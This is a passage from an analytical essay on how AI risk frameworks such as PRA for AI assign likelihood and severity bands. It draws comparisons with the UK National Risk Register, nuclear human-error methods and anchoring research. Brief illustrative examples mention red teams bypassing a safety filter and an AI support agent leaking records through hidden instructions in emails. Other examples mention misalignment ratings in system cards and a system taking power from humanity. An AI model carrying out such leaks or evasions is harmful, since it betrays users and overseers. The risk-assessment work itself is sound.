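Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is ordinary probability theory and works well with numbers, but with bands the uncertainty in each step multiplies too. Suppose the assessor gives the three steps LL-8, LL-7 and LL-8. The lowest possible probability is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, and the highest is 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 10, so the scenario could be LL-5, LL-6 or LL-7. Each further step widens the range by another factor of ten, so with six steps the top would be a million times the bottom.

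The ends of that range are unlikely if the errors are independent, because all three probabilities would have to be near the same edge of their bands. If each one is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, the product has a two-in-three chance of being LL-6 and a one-in-six chance of being each of the other two. But the same person often estimates every step, and someone who underestimates attackers will probably rate both misuse and harm too low, so the errors compound.

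When each tenfold band is represented by its midpoint, the final level can depend on which kind of midpoint is used, even if the assessor's judgements are the same. The ordinary midpoints are 55%, 5.5% and 55%, which multiply to 1.7%, or LL-7. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 32%, 3.2% and 32%, which multiply to 0.32%, or LL-6.

Assessors can avoid most of this by choosing a level only at the end. If they estimate the three steps at 30% to 60%, 2% to 5% and 20% to 50%, the scenario's probability is between 0.12% and 1.5%. Most of that range is in LL-6, with a small part in LL-7. The steps have the same levels as before, but the final range is much narrower because the assessors kept the percentages. PRA for AI's documentation rules ask for level estimates for the relevant steps, so assessors who follow them should also write down the underlying percentages.

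The problem of units also arises when test results are used to estimate the likelihood of individual steps. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team (testers who deliberately attack a system) gets past a safety filter 30% of the time. They advise using the result as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembles the scenario. The success rate is per attempt, but the scenario depends on whether an attacker succeeds at any point in the period. This difference doesn't affect the level at 30%, but it would with a better filter. A success rate of 0.5% is LL-6, yet an attacker with 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance of getting through at least once, which is LL-8.

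The word "if" in the formula also matters because one failure can make another more likely. Suppose a system has two filters and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, both miss 0.25% of these requests, which is LL-6. But two filters trained on similar data may miss many of the same requests. If the second misses 90% of the requests that the first misses, both miss 4.5%, which is LL-7. Wisakanto and colleagues warn about such dependencies. For clusters of related scenarios, they suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by their conditional probabilities.

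The likelihood level also depends on how finely an assessor divides the scenarios. If there are twelve independent routes to the same harm, each with a 2% probability, each route is LL-7, but the chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is 22%, or LL-8. PRA for AI's workbook takes the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of system characteristics and doesn't add their probabilities. An assessor who writes twelve narrow scenarios can therefore report a lower likelihood than one who writes a single broad scenario, even though the underlying risk is the same.

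### The UK National Risk Register

Governments also use likelihood bands for national emergencies, with narrower bands and stricter rules about the period assessed. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers the most serious dangers to the country, from pandemics to cyber attacks. Its companion, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), gives the five likelihood bands and the periods they cover. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but malicious acts over two because such threats can change much more quickly.

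Both kinds of risk appear on the same axis. The last two columns below show each band as a yearly probability, assuming the risk is constant over the period.

| Score | Band | Yearly probability, non-malicious risks | Yearly probability, malicious risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | Above 25% | Above 5.6% | Above 13.4% |
| **4** | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5.6% | 2.5% to 13.4% |
| **3** | 1% to 5% | 0.2% to 1% | 0.5% to 2.5% |
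| **2** | 0.2% to 1% | 0.04% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| **1** | Below 0.2% | Below 0.04% | Below 0.1% |

A flood and a cyber attack that each have a 2% chance of occurring in any given year get different scores. The flood scores 4 because its probability is assessed over five years, which makes it 9.6%, while the attack scores 3 because its probability is assessed over two years, which makes it 4%. The two scores aren't comparable, even though officials have a good reason to forecast hostile acts over a shorter period. Printing a yearly probability beside each score would let readers compare the two risks.

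The limits have been stable for some years. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, used the same five bands in experiments with the British public. They describe each likelihood category as five times the one before, though the top band is slightly narrower than that pattern would make it, because no probability can exceed 100%.

The Register's scale is more detailed than the one in PRA for AI at high probabilities and much less detailed at low ones. It separates a 12% risk from a 90% risk, which PRA for AI does not. But everything below 1 in 500 scores 1, so risks of 1 in 600 and 1 in a billion get the same score. This scale suits a document for emergency planners, who need to know what they may face in the next few years. It would be little help in judging whether a safeguard had reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in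 100,000.

Each likelihood in the Register is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. For "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, the UK government gives a probability of 5% to 25% and assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. A milder outbreak could be far more probable without affecting that score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page, which accompanies an earlier edition, defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the scenario occurs "at least once in the assessment timescale". This phrase specifies both the outcome and the unit, unlike "per attempt" in PRA for AI.

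The Register's assessors also estimate likelihood before assigning a band. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, also from an earlier edition, government departments use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the likelihood of non-malicious risks as a percentage, then convert it to a score from 1 to 5. The percentage remains available for further calculation. Assessors of advanced AI can likewise estimate a rough range before assigning a band.

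AI itself has no position on this scale. The UK government classes AI's evolving impact as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, and analyses such risks separately. AI appears in the Register through sudden events it could make worse, such as automated cyber attacks. The separation makes sense because a frequency such as "at least once in five years" describes power cuts better than it describes a gradual loss of jobs. An assessor who wants a likelihood for a gradual harm first has to turn it into an event with a threshold, such as "unemployment rises by two percentage points within five years".

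### When the level is a word

Officials and companies often report a likelihood in words alone. British intelligence analysts have a standard vocabulary in which "remote chance" means 0% to 5% and "almost certain" means 95% to 100%, according to the cybersecurity news outlet The Record. "Remote chance" covers three of the Register's five likelihood bands, so a planner who reads it can't tell whether the analyst means 1 in 25 or 1 in a million.

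Australian officials who assess a government AI project match each risk to a likelihood descriptor. The Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance specifies that the first rating covers normal operation with only existing or standard controls, and that a separate "residual" rating applies after the project team adds new ones. Without this rule, two officials could rate the same chatbot risk differently merely because only one of them assumed that a person would check the chatbot's answers.

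The Australian Government tells officials to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree. PRA for AI has a similar rule for teams, which discuss large differences and then use the highest remaining estimate. This protects against complacency, but the result is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, and a poorly understood risk can outrank a well-understood one that is more probable. The rule is also best applied once, to the final rating, because an assessor who raised the likelihood of each of a scenario's three steps by one tenfold band could overstate the scenario's probability a thousandfold.

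Even a published key doesn't ensure that readers understand a word as the writer meant it. The best-known experiments tested terms from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even among people who had the IPCC's key. Using samples from 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their answers were closer to the official meanings when the sentence included the numerical range beside the term.

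These readers were members of the public interpreting climate reports, so the effect may be larger or smaller for professional AI assessors. The direction of the error is still worrying for rare harms, because each band spans a factor of ten and a small shift towards 50% crosses several of them. If a writer uses "very unlikely" to mean 0.05% and a reader takes it to mean 15%, the reader is off by only about 15 percentage points but has moved from LL-5 to LL-8.

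AI companies use such words for some of their most important judgements. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model and its safety tests, rated overall alignment risk as "very low". The September card for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, rated misalignment risk as "low". Both phrases concern the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The two ratings alone don't show that this risk rose, because "overall alignment risk" and "misalignment risk" may not cover exactly the same harms, and a rating of risk, unlike a rating of likelihood, also depends on severity. The change could be enormous if "very low" meant a probability below 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant up to 1 in 100, but it could be only a change of wording if both meant about 1 in 1,000.

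## How a case is placed by comparing it with reference examples

To decide which band a scenario belongs in, most people start by thinking of something similar that has already happened and asking how the new case differs. PRA for AI includes this comparison in its method, but Wisakanto and colleagues don't give steps for measuring the difference, or "delta", or a formula for applying it. For severity, they say the comparison should produce an estimated amount of each relevant kind of harm, the level that amount corresponds to, and the range of levels the scenario could reach.

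The following procedure is a reconstruction that fits their description:

1. Choose a reference example that resembles the case and whose size is known.
2. List the differences that would make the harm larger or smaller.
3. Express each difference as a multiplier. A multiplier of 2 doubles the harm, 0.5 halves it, and 1 leaves it unchanged.
4. Multiply the reference amount by all the multipliers.
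5. Find the band that contains the result.

With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log(harm) = log(reference harm) + log(m₁) + log(m₂) + … + log(mₙ)

Here m₁ to mₙ are the multipliers, and the sum of their logarithms is the delta. On a base-10 scale, a delta of 1 means ten times the reference and a delta of −1 means a tenth of it. Each PRA for AI likelihood band from LL-1 to LL-8 is one unit wide, so a delta of 1 moves a rare harm up exactly one level. The severity bands for deaths widen from 1.3 units at HSL-1 to about 2.2 at HSL-5. Tripling the deaths therefore moves a case by more than a third of the width of HSL-1 but less than a quarter of the width of HSL-5.

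Comparing levels directly is quicker than comparing amounts, but it ignores where in the band the reference example lies. An assessor might reason that a scenario is "about twice as bad as an HSL-3 event, so probably still HSL-3", but that depends on the event. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and twice as many deaths would still be HSL-3. A disaster with 30,000 deaths is also HSL-3, but doubling it gives HSL-4.

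### A severity case based on NotPetya

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled computers at companies around the world. Fortune (2018) reported billions of dollars in damage and said that the shipping company Maersk alone spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of PCs and servers. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, which makes NotPetya an HSL-3 event.

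Suppose attackers use an AI coding agent to write similar malware and hide it in an update to a popular payroll program. The assessor finds three differences that matter. (The scenario and its multipliers are invented.)

| Difference | Reason | Multiplier | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach** | Three times as many companies install the update | 3 | $30 billion |
| **Duration** | The malware keeps changing and reinfects machines, so the disruption lasts four times as long | 4 | $120 billion |
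| **Recovery** | More companies can keep working by hand, so each day of disruption costs half as much | 0.5 | $60 billion |

In base-10 logarithms, the reference example is 10 ($10 billion), and the three multipliers add 0.48, add 0.60 and subtract 0.30, which gives 10.78, or $60 billion. The case is HSL-4 if that level starts at $40 billion, as printed, but HSL-3 if HSL-4 starts at $400 billion, as the designers probably intended.

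The multipliers are rough guesses, so the assessor should also work out a range. Suppose each multiplier could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. The damage is then between $18 billion and $200 billion. That range spans parts of HSL-3 and HSL-4 with the printed threshold, but lies entirely within HSL-3 if the threshold is $400 billion. If the assessor is too pessimistic or too optimistic about all three multipliers, the combined error is a factor of eight. The range is then $7.5 billion to $480 billion, which spans parts of both levels with either threshold.

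The $10 billion starting figure is also uncertain. At the end of 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations cited a count of $1.2 billion in its *Year in Review*, covering only companies that had reported losses, and expected the real cost to be much higher. Later figures for six of the largest victims add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion must come from other losses that are harder to check. An assessor who started from the early count would have placed NotPetya in HSL-2 and the new attack at $7.2 billion, barely inside HSL-3. If the White House estimate could be off by a factor of two, the range for the new attack widens to between $15 billion and $240 billion.

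The formula works well here because the damage is the product of the number of companies, the days of disruption and the cost per day. It works less well when the differences overlap, because the same effect is then counted twice. For example, if the assessor added a multiplier of 2 for "more skilled attackers", the estimate would rise to $120 billion. But skilled attackers do more damage mainly by reaching more companies and keeping them offline longer, and the table already includes both effects. The comparison also covers only money. NotPetya is a poor reference for deaths, so an assessor who expects the malware to reach hospitals needs another example to estimate them.

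### A likelihood case based on odds

Multiplying a probability by a factor can give an impossible result. If a harm has a 20% probability and a new feature makes it "ten times as likely", multiplication gives 200%. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this problem. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% probability corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds have no upper limit, and they always convert back to a probability below 100%.

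Suppose a company wants to know how likely its new AI customer service agent is to leak customer records within a year. Of 1,000 simpler agents that companies ran for a year, 20 leaked records, so the reference probability is 2%, or LL-7. The new agent reads emails from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions, so the assessor multiplies the odds by 5. The agent can also send files without a person's approval, so the assessor multiplies the odds by another 2. The odds rise from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%, or LL-8. If each multiplier could be off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the probability is between 7% and 35%, so LL-7 is still possible.

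The table below compares three ways of applying a tenfold difference.

| Reference probability | Probability × 10 | Odds × 10 | Ten independent opportunities instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02%** | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| **2%** | 20% | 17% | 18% |
| **20%** | 200% | 71% | 89% |

For rare harms, the choice makes almost no difference. For common ones, the right choice depends on what the multiplier means. If the only difference is that the new agent has ten times as many independent opportunities to leak records, the last column is right. Multiplying the odds is exactly right when the difference is evidence, such as a warning sign that is ten times as common among agents that later leak records as among those that don't. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. A judgement such as "this feature makes it much riskier" fits neither case exactly,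 and multiplying the odds is then just a convenient way to keep the probability below 100%.

The reference often affects a case's placement more than the method does. If the 2% had come from one leak among 50 agents instead of 20 among 1,000, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.05% to 11%. That range spans four likelihood levels, from LL-5 to LL-8, before the assessor applies any multiplier.

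Assessors can't express some differences as multipliers. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors refine the initial level with "arguments from inability", which show that a system lacks something the scenario requires. If the customer service agent has no access to customer records, it can't leak them, however many emails it reads. An assessor who treated the lack of access as a multiplier of, say, 0.1 would greatly overstate the risk.

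### How nuclear engineers adjust a known error rate

Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants have used similar methods for decades. One of the best known is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst starts with a standard error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for working conditions. In the method's manual, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (2005) set the starting rate at 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action.

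According to Boring and Blackman, the analyst then rates eight "performance shaping factors", such as stress, available time and the quality of written procedures, and applies a multiplier for each. NRC guidance sets out the calculation in five steps. The analyst classifies the task, rates the factors, calculates the adjusted probability, allows for dependence between errors, and checks the result against a minimum value.

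Take an operator who has to diagnose a fault under high stress (a multiplier of 2), with poor procedures (5) and little experience (10). Together the multipliers come to 100, which would turn a 1 in 100 error rate into a certainty. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes an adjustment that reduces double counting when several factors share the same influence. If p is the starting rate and m is the combined multiplier, the manual's formula for three or more unfavourable factors is:

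adjusted probability = (p × m) ÷ (p × (m − 1) + 1)

This gives the operator a 50% chance of error. The SPAR-H formula is equivalent to multiplying the odds by m, the same calculation as in the customer service case. It keeps the probability below 100%, but it corrects only crudely for double counting, because it gives the same result whether the three factors overlap completely or not at all.

SPAR-H has two advantages over the deltas in PRA for AI. First, its multipliers are fixed, so two analysts who agree that procedures are poor both use 5. With PRA for AI, two assessors of the payroll attack could agree that companies have become better at working by hand, yet one could choose a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 0.2. Second, Boring and Blackman trace many of SPAR-H's multipliers to an older handbook of error rates, with expert judgement filling the gaps, while AI assessors have no comparable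 handbook.

Even in nuclear safety, the assumption that factors multiply is disputed. The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds the effects of most factors instead. The NRC funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the basis for this approach, and the laboratory reviewed the literature and interviewed developers of such methods. If the effects of the operator's three multipliers were added, they would increase the error rate by 1, 4 and 9 times its starting value, bringing it to 15 times the starting rate, or a 15% chance of error instead of 50%. In the payroll case, adding the effects would give $55 billion instead of $60 billion. The choice between adding and multiplying matters more when several large multipliers all move the estimate in the same direction, as may well happen with a severe AI scenario.

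The Success Likelihood Index Method (SLIM), which Embrey and colleagues (1984) developed in work for the NRC, does without multipliers. Experts decide how much each factor matters, rate every task on each factor, and combine the ratings into a single index. They then use two tasks with known error rates to convert the index into a probability:

log(error probability) = a × index + b

The two known tasks determine a and b. Suppose a task with an index of 30 has an error rate of 1 in 100, and one with an index of 80 has a rate of 1 in 10,000. A new task with an index of 55 is halfway between them, so its estimated error rate is 1 in 1,000. The experts only have to judge the working conditions, because the error rates come from the reference tasks. But if one of those rates is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate for the new task is wrong by a factor of about three. For most AI risks, assessors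 would struggle to find even two events that share the same factors and have known probabilities.

### Past events, games of chance and invented scenarios

A reference example needs to show how large a band is and be similar enough to the case that the assessor can list the differences, but few examples do both well.

Past events with a measured outcome come closest to working as reference examples. An assessor can list the differences between NotPetya and another cyber attack because both spread through software and stop companies working. Hurricane Katrina shows how much damage belongs in HSL-3, but it has little in common with malware. An assessor could list the differences between a hurricane and an AI attack, but would have no obvious multipliers for them.

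Games of chance are at the other extreme. The probability of throwing a six or getting seven heads in a row is exact and doesn't depend on anyone's records, but a die has no features in common with an AI system, so the assessor can only ask which of the two events is more probable. Bets can make this comparison concrete. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes interviews in which an expert chooses between betting on the uncertain event and betting on a coloured sector of a spinning wheel, for the same prize. The interviewer changes the size of the sector until the expert has no preference, and the sector's share of the wheel is then the expert's probability. Dice and coins can be used in the same way. An assessor who would rather bet on seven heads in a row than on the AI scenario thinks the scenario's probability is below 1 in 128. This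 works less well for very rare events, because few people have any feel for the difference between 17 heads in a row and 20, although 17 is eight times as probable.

Most AI harms have no similar past event, so designers also invent examples. PRA for AI has a Risk Detail Table that groups the example scenarios mentioned earlier by the feature of the AI system that causes the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues publish the part of that table that covers reasoning, which is summarised below.

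| Level | Harm from an ability that works too well | Harm from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **HSL-1** | A new scam steals about $20 million | People rely on outdated or flawed reasoning |
| **HSL-2** | A group becomes too dependent on the system and loses knowledge | Overconfident predictions cause "additional tragic harms" |
| **HSL-3** | Manipulated information in an emergency causes thousands of casualties | Bad predictions lead to disastrous decisions at a nuclear plant or in a financial market |
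| **HSL-4** | Devastating cyber attacks damage data worldwide | Side effects such as contamination cost $500 billion |
| **HSL-5** | The system enables unprecedented social control | A system that runs much of the economy misunderstands its goals |
| **HSL-6** | The system creates new weapons of mass destruction or takes power from humanity | Bad geopolitical advice leads to preventable catastrophes |

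These scenarios can help an assessor think of possible harms, and the column for failures shows that an AI system doesn't have to be highly capable to be dangerous. They are less useful for measuring a delta, because only three of the twelve cells give an amount to multiply: the $20 million scam, the thousands of casualties and the $500 billion loss. An assessor who expects a similar scam to steal 30 times as much can calculate $600 million and choose HSL-2, but can't do the same for a system that enables twice as much social control, because the scenario gives no amount to double.

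Some of the examples are also circular because they repeat the name of the level they are meant to illustrate, which gives an assessor little help in deciding what belongs there. HSL-2 is named "tragic", and its example of a failure involves "tragic harms". HSL-4 is named "devastating", and its example of excessive ability involves devastating attacks.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix* to Australia's AI guidance, the consequence table quoted earlier, covers eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, privacy and damage to public trust. Officials can compare a case with its verbal descriptions one feature at a time, though they can't multiply them. Suppose the benefits chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a second language, and the office needs months of work to fix it. A "minor" accessibility problem is short-term and staff address it once they find it, so this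 one is worse. A "moderate" problem may affect certain groups more than others and takes substantial effort to resolve, which fits. A "major" problem brings ongoing delays and widespread distress, which the office doesn't expect, so the official chooses "moderate".

A case is hard to place when its features match different severity bands. In the table's privacy row, a "minor" breach affects a small group and ends quickly, while a "major" one affects a large part of the population. The table doesn't show where to put a breach that affects a small group for ten years. Many of its descriptions also mix the harm with the agency's response, such as how quickly staff notice a mistake. Two chatbots could discriminate in the same way and get different severity ratings because one office checks its logs more often. The difference may be a fair forecast of the total harm, but officials should then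 avoid lowering the likelihood rating for the same checks.

The table's most concrete example is in the row for public trust, where the "severe" level is illustrated by a minister saying they have lost confidence in the agency. Officials can easily tell whether this has happened, but it measures the political reaction better than the harm to the public.

### The evidence for comparing

One argument for reference examples is that people judge differences more reliably than absolute amounts. Experiments on simple sensations support this. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed studies in which listeners could reliably identify only about six pitches when they heard one tone at a time, even though people can hear much smaller differences between two tones played in succession. PRA for AI has more likelihood levels than the six or so pitches listeners could identify,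 and AI catastrophes are harder to judge than tones.

People may never make purely absolute judgements. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) explains experimental results with a model in which people judge each item by comparing it with the one before. If people assessing AI risks do something similar, those without a reference example still compare each scenario with something, perhaps the previous one on the list or a disaster in the morning's news. A written reference replaces this accidental comparison with one that others can see. This is probably the best psychological argument for using reference examples, and it doesn't require people to be particularly good at judging differences.

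The evidence from more complicated judgements is weaker. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) showed how to build a scale from many answers to the question "Which of these is greater?" If 95% of judges think one crime is worse than another, the scale places the two further apart than a pair that divides the judges 55 to 45. Examiners now use the same idea to grade essays. Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 such assessments and found that each piece of work needed at least 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) argue that supporters of the method have treated its psychological basis superficially and haven't made a complete case that comparing is better.

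Estimating a delta is also harder than what those judges do. They only say which essay is better, and the distances between essays come from combining many answers. The assessor has to say how much worse one disaster would be than another, often after a single comparison. The essay studies therefore give more support to having several assessors rank scenarios against each other than to asking one assessor for a multiplier such as 4.

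Reference examples should also help assessors use the same standard. In the 1960s, psychologists had a similar problem with staff appraisals, where one manager's "good" was another's "average". Smith and Kendall (1963) asked nurses to write examples of behaviour that illustrated different levels of performance. A second group then sorted the examples into categories without seeing the original ones. The researchers dropped examples that people sorted or rated differently. The resulting scales had carefully tested examples but improved actual ratings only modestly. Landy and Farr (1980) reviewed the research on performance ratings and concluded that the format of the scale made little difference.

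AI risk scales have been tested less than those appraisal forms. Saeri and colleagues also anchor their levels with examples, such as a brief failure of traffic lights or a local power cut for "negligible" damage to infrastructure, but their pilot had only six experts. Some of the experts from other high-risk industries who reviewed PRA for AI suggested that assessors do calibration exercises before they start. Smith and Kendall's sorting test would be an easy one to run. CARMA could remove the levels from the Risk Detail Table, ask assessors to match each scenario to a level, and rewrite any scenarios that end up in the wrong place. It would first need to reword the examples that use the name of their own level.

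The most practical benefit of deltas is that other people can check them. The Digital Transformation Agency requires officials to explain each rating and record the assumptions behind it, and PRA for AI has similar rules. An explanation such as "serious attack, many companies affected" satisfies these rules but gives a reviewer little to examine. A list of multipliers gives the reviewer more to check. An assessor can still decide on a level first and choose multipliers to match, but must defend each one.

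Writing down the multipliers also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose a second assessor of the payroll attack agrees with the first about its reach and cost per day but expects the disruption to last no longer than NotPetya's, and so estimates $15 billion rather than $60 billion. If both had written down only a level, their team would have to argue about whether the attack was "severe" or "devastating". With the multipliers, they can see that they disagree only about recovery time, and they can ask a few companies to time a rebuild of their payroll systems from backups.

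## Where comparison with reference examples goes wrong

Writing down multipliers lets a reviewer check each adjustment, but the estimate still depends on the reference example it starts from. About half of the examples in PRA for AI's likelihood table are in the wrong band, even though likelihood examples should be easy to place, since anyone can calculate the odds of a throw of dice.

### An audit of the likelihood examples

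The table in the third version of the paper by Wisakanto and colleagues has two examples for each level from LL-8 to LL-1. Seven of the 16 involve dice, coins or cards and have exact probabilities. Four of those seven belong in a different band, as do some of the other examples.

| Example | Level in the table | Probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A major league baseball player hits a home run in one at-bat** | LL-8 | About 1 in 30 | LL-7 |
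| **Seven heads in a row** | LL-7 | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
| **A double six three times running** | LL-6 | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| **A mediocre bowler bowls a perfect game** | LL-6 | About 1 in 60,000 | LL-4 |
| **A straight flush on the first deal** | LL-5 | 1 in 72,193 | LL-4 |
| **Four of a kind in poker** | LL-4 | 1 in 4,165 | LL-5 |
| **An amateur golfer hits a hole-in-one in a round** | LL-3 | About 1 in 3,000 | LL-5 |
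| **One ticket wins the US Powerball jackpot** | LL-1 | 1 in 292 million | None |

The poker figures come from counting hands. There are 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, of which 624 contain four of a kind and 36 are straight flushes below a royal flush. The sporting figures are estimates. A perfect game takes 12 strikes in a row, so a bowler who strikes 40% of the time has a 0.4^12 chance of bowling one, or about 1 in 60,000. To reach LL-6, the bowler would need to strike between 56% and 68% of the time, as professionals do. For golf, the usual estimate is 1 in 12,500 for an amateur's shot at a short hole, and a round has about four such holes. The table's lottery example is only "a major lottery". Some smaller lotteries fit LL-1, but Powerball falls in the gap between LL-1 and LL-0.

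Even a familiar risk such as lightning may not have an agreed figure. Wisakanto and colleagues place a lightning strike on a random person in a given year at LL-2, the band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for turning small probabilities into simple scores, uses an average of 1,000 victims a year in the United States, which is roughly 1 in 250,000, or LL-3. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) cites the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for a chance of less than 1 in a million, which fits LL-2. Both figures are for Americans, and a farm worker in the tropics probably faces a much higher risk.

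An assessor who uses the printed ranges and ignores the examples will avoid these errors, but the examples are there because most people have little feel for a range such as 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Suppose an assessor who plays poker thinks that one scenario is about as probable as four of a kind and another about as probable as a straight flush. The first is 17 times as probable as the second, but an assessor going by the examples would give the first LL-4 and the second LL-5, so the less probable scenario would get the higher level. The dice example causes a larger error. A scenario as probable as three double sixes in a row (1 in 46,656) would get LL-6, but the lowest probability in that band is 1 in 1,000, about 47 times as high.

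These examples are easy to fix. Six heads in a row (1 in 64) would fit LL-7, three sixes on three dice (1 in 216) would fit LL-6, and the two poker hands could swap places. Printing the probability beside each example would also help assessors spot mistakes.

### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

A correct example can still mislead, because people tend to stay too close to the number they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

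In another of their experiments, school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little. An assessor who combines several multipliers in their head could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to write out the calculation.

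Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measured the effect by dividing the gap between two groups' median estimates by the gap between their anchors, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that estimates move as far as the anchors do. People who first considered whether Mount Everest was taller than 2,000 feet gave a median height of 8,000 feet, while those who considered 45,500 feet gave 42,550, a score of 0.79. The average across all questions was about 0.5. The wheel experiment scores 0.36 on the same measure. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four of the questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study for all four.

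Unlike a number from a spun wheel, a reference example carries information, so staying fairly close to it can be sensible. But professionals also give too much weight to an informative number. Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents tour a house and read a detailed file on it, and varied only the asking price. The agents valued the house at $67,811 on average when the asking price was $65,900, and at $75,190 when it was $83,900. Their average valuation rose by 41% of the increase in asking price, even though they could inspect the house. Plous (1989) found anchoring in estimates of the probability of nuclear war too. People who first considered a 1% chance gave lower estimates than people who first considered a very high one.

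In a company, assessors may anchor on a colleague's remark. Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that a preliminary analysis or an assessor's own first impression can have the same effect. Wisakanto and colleagues list anchoring on examples as a limitation of probabilistic risk assessment for AI, and worry that it could keep assessors from considering unusual risks.

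Suppose that assessors estimating likelihood cover only half the distance from a reference to the right answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. (The fraction is illustrative, since the experiments above used ordinary scales and other subjects.) If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an assessor who starts from a 1 in 100 event stops at about 1 in 3,200, 32 times too high. An assessor who starts from a 1 in 10 million event stops at 1 in 1 million, ten times too low. Averaging the two on the logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 56,000, within a factor of two of the true probability. An assessor should therefore make two estimates, one starting from a reference that is clearly too high and one from a reference that is clearly too low, and average them this way.

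Deciding first whether a risk ranks above or below the reference example may also help. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that people with an incentive to be accurate adjusted further from a given number when they were sure whether the answer lay above or below it.

### Relative estimates in software projects

Software developers often estimate a task by comparing it with another, so their work is a closer parallel to deltas than wheels and mountains are. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik (2020) tested whether the order of the tasks affects the estimates. In one experiment, 104 software professionals estimated the effort for four large tasks and five small ones in random order. Estimates for a large task were 24% lower on average when it followed a small one, and estimates for a small task were 25% higher when it followed a large one. The effect was not significantly smaller among more competent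 developers. In the other experiment, 362 professionals estimated three tasks of similar size, and the estimates rose by 10% from the first to the second and 3% from the second to the third.

A 25% shift is small compared with a tenfold band. If probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it would change the likelihood level in only about one case in ten. But AI scenarios differ far more in size than software tasks do, so neighbouring scenarios could influence each other's estimates more strongly. PRA for AI also has assessors work through a taxonomy of system characteristics. If every member of a team follows it in the same order, they may all make the same error, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Giving each assessor a different order would take no extra effort.

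### A survey with and without reference events

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute shows how far reference examples might move estimates of catastrophe. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then completed the phrase "1 in X".

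| Event by 2100 | Median in the original survey | Median with reference events and "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human extinction** | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| **Extinction caused by AI** | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In PRA for AI's terms, both medians fell from LL-7 to LL-1.

One reading is that the new format made the answers more accurate. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those numbers look small. The "1 in X" format makes it as easy to write a million as a hundred, and the examples show what such numbers mean.

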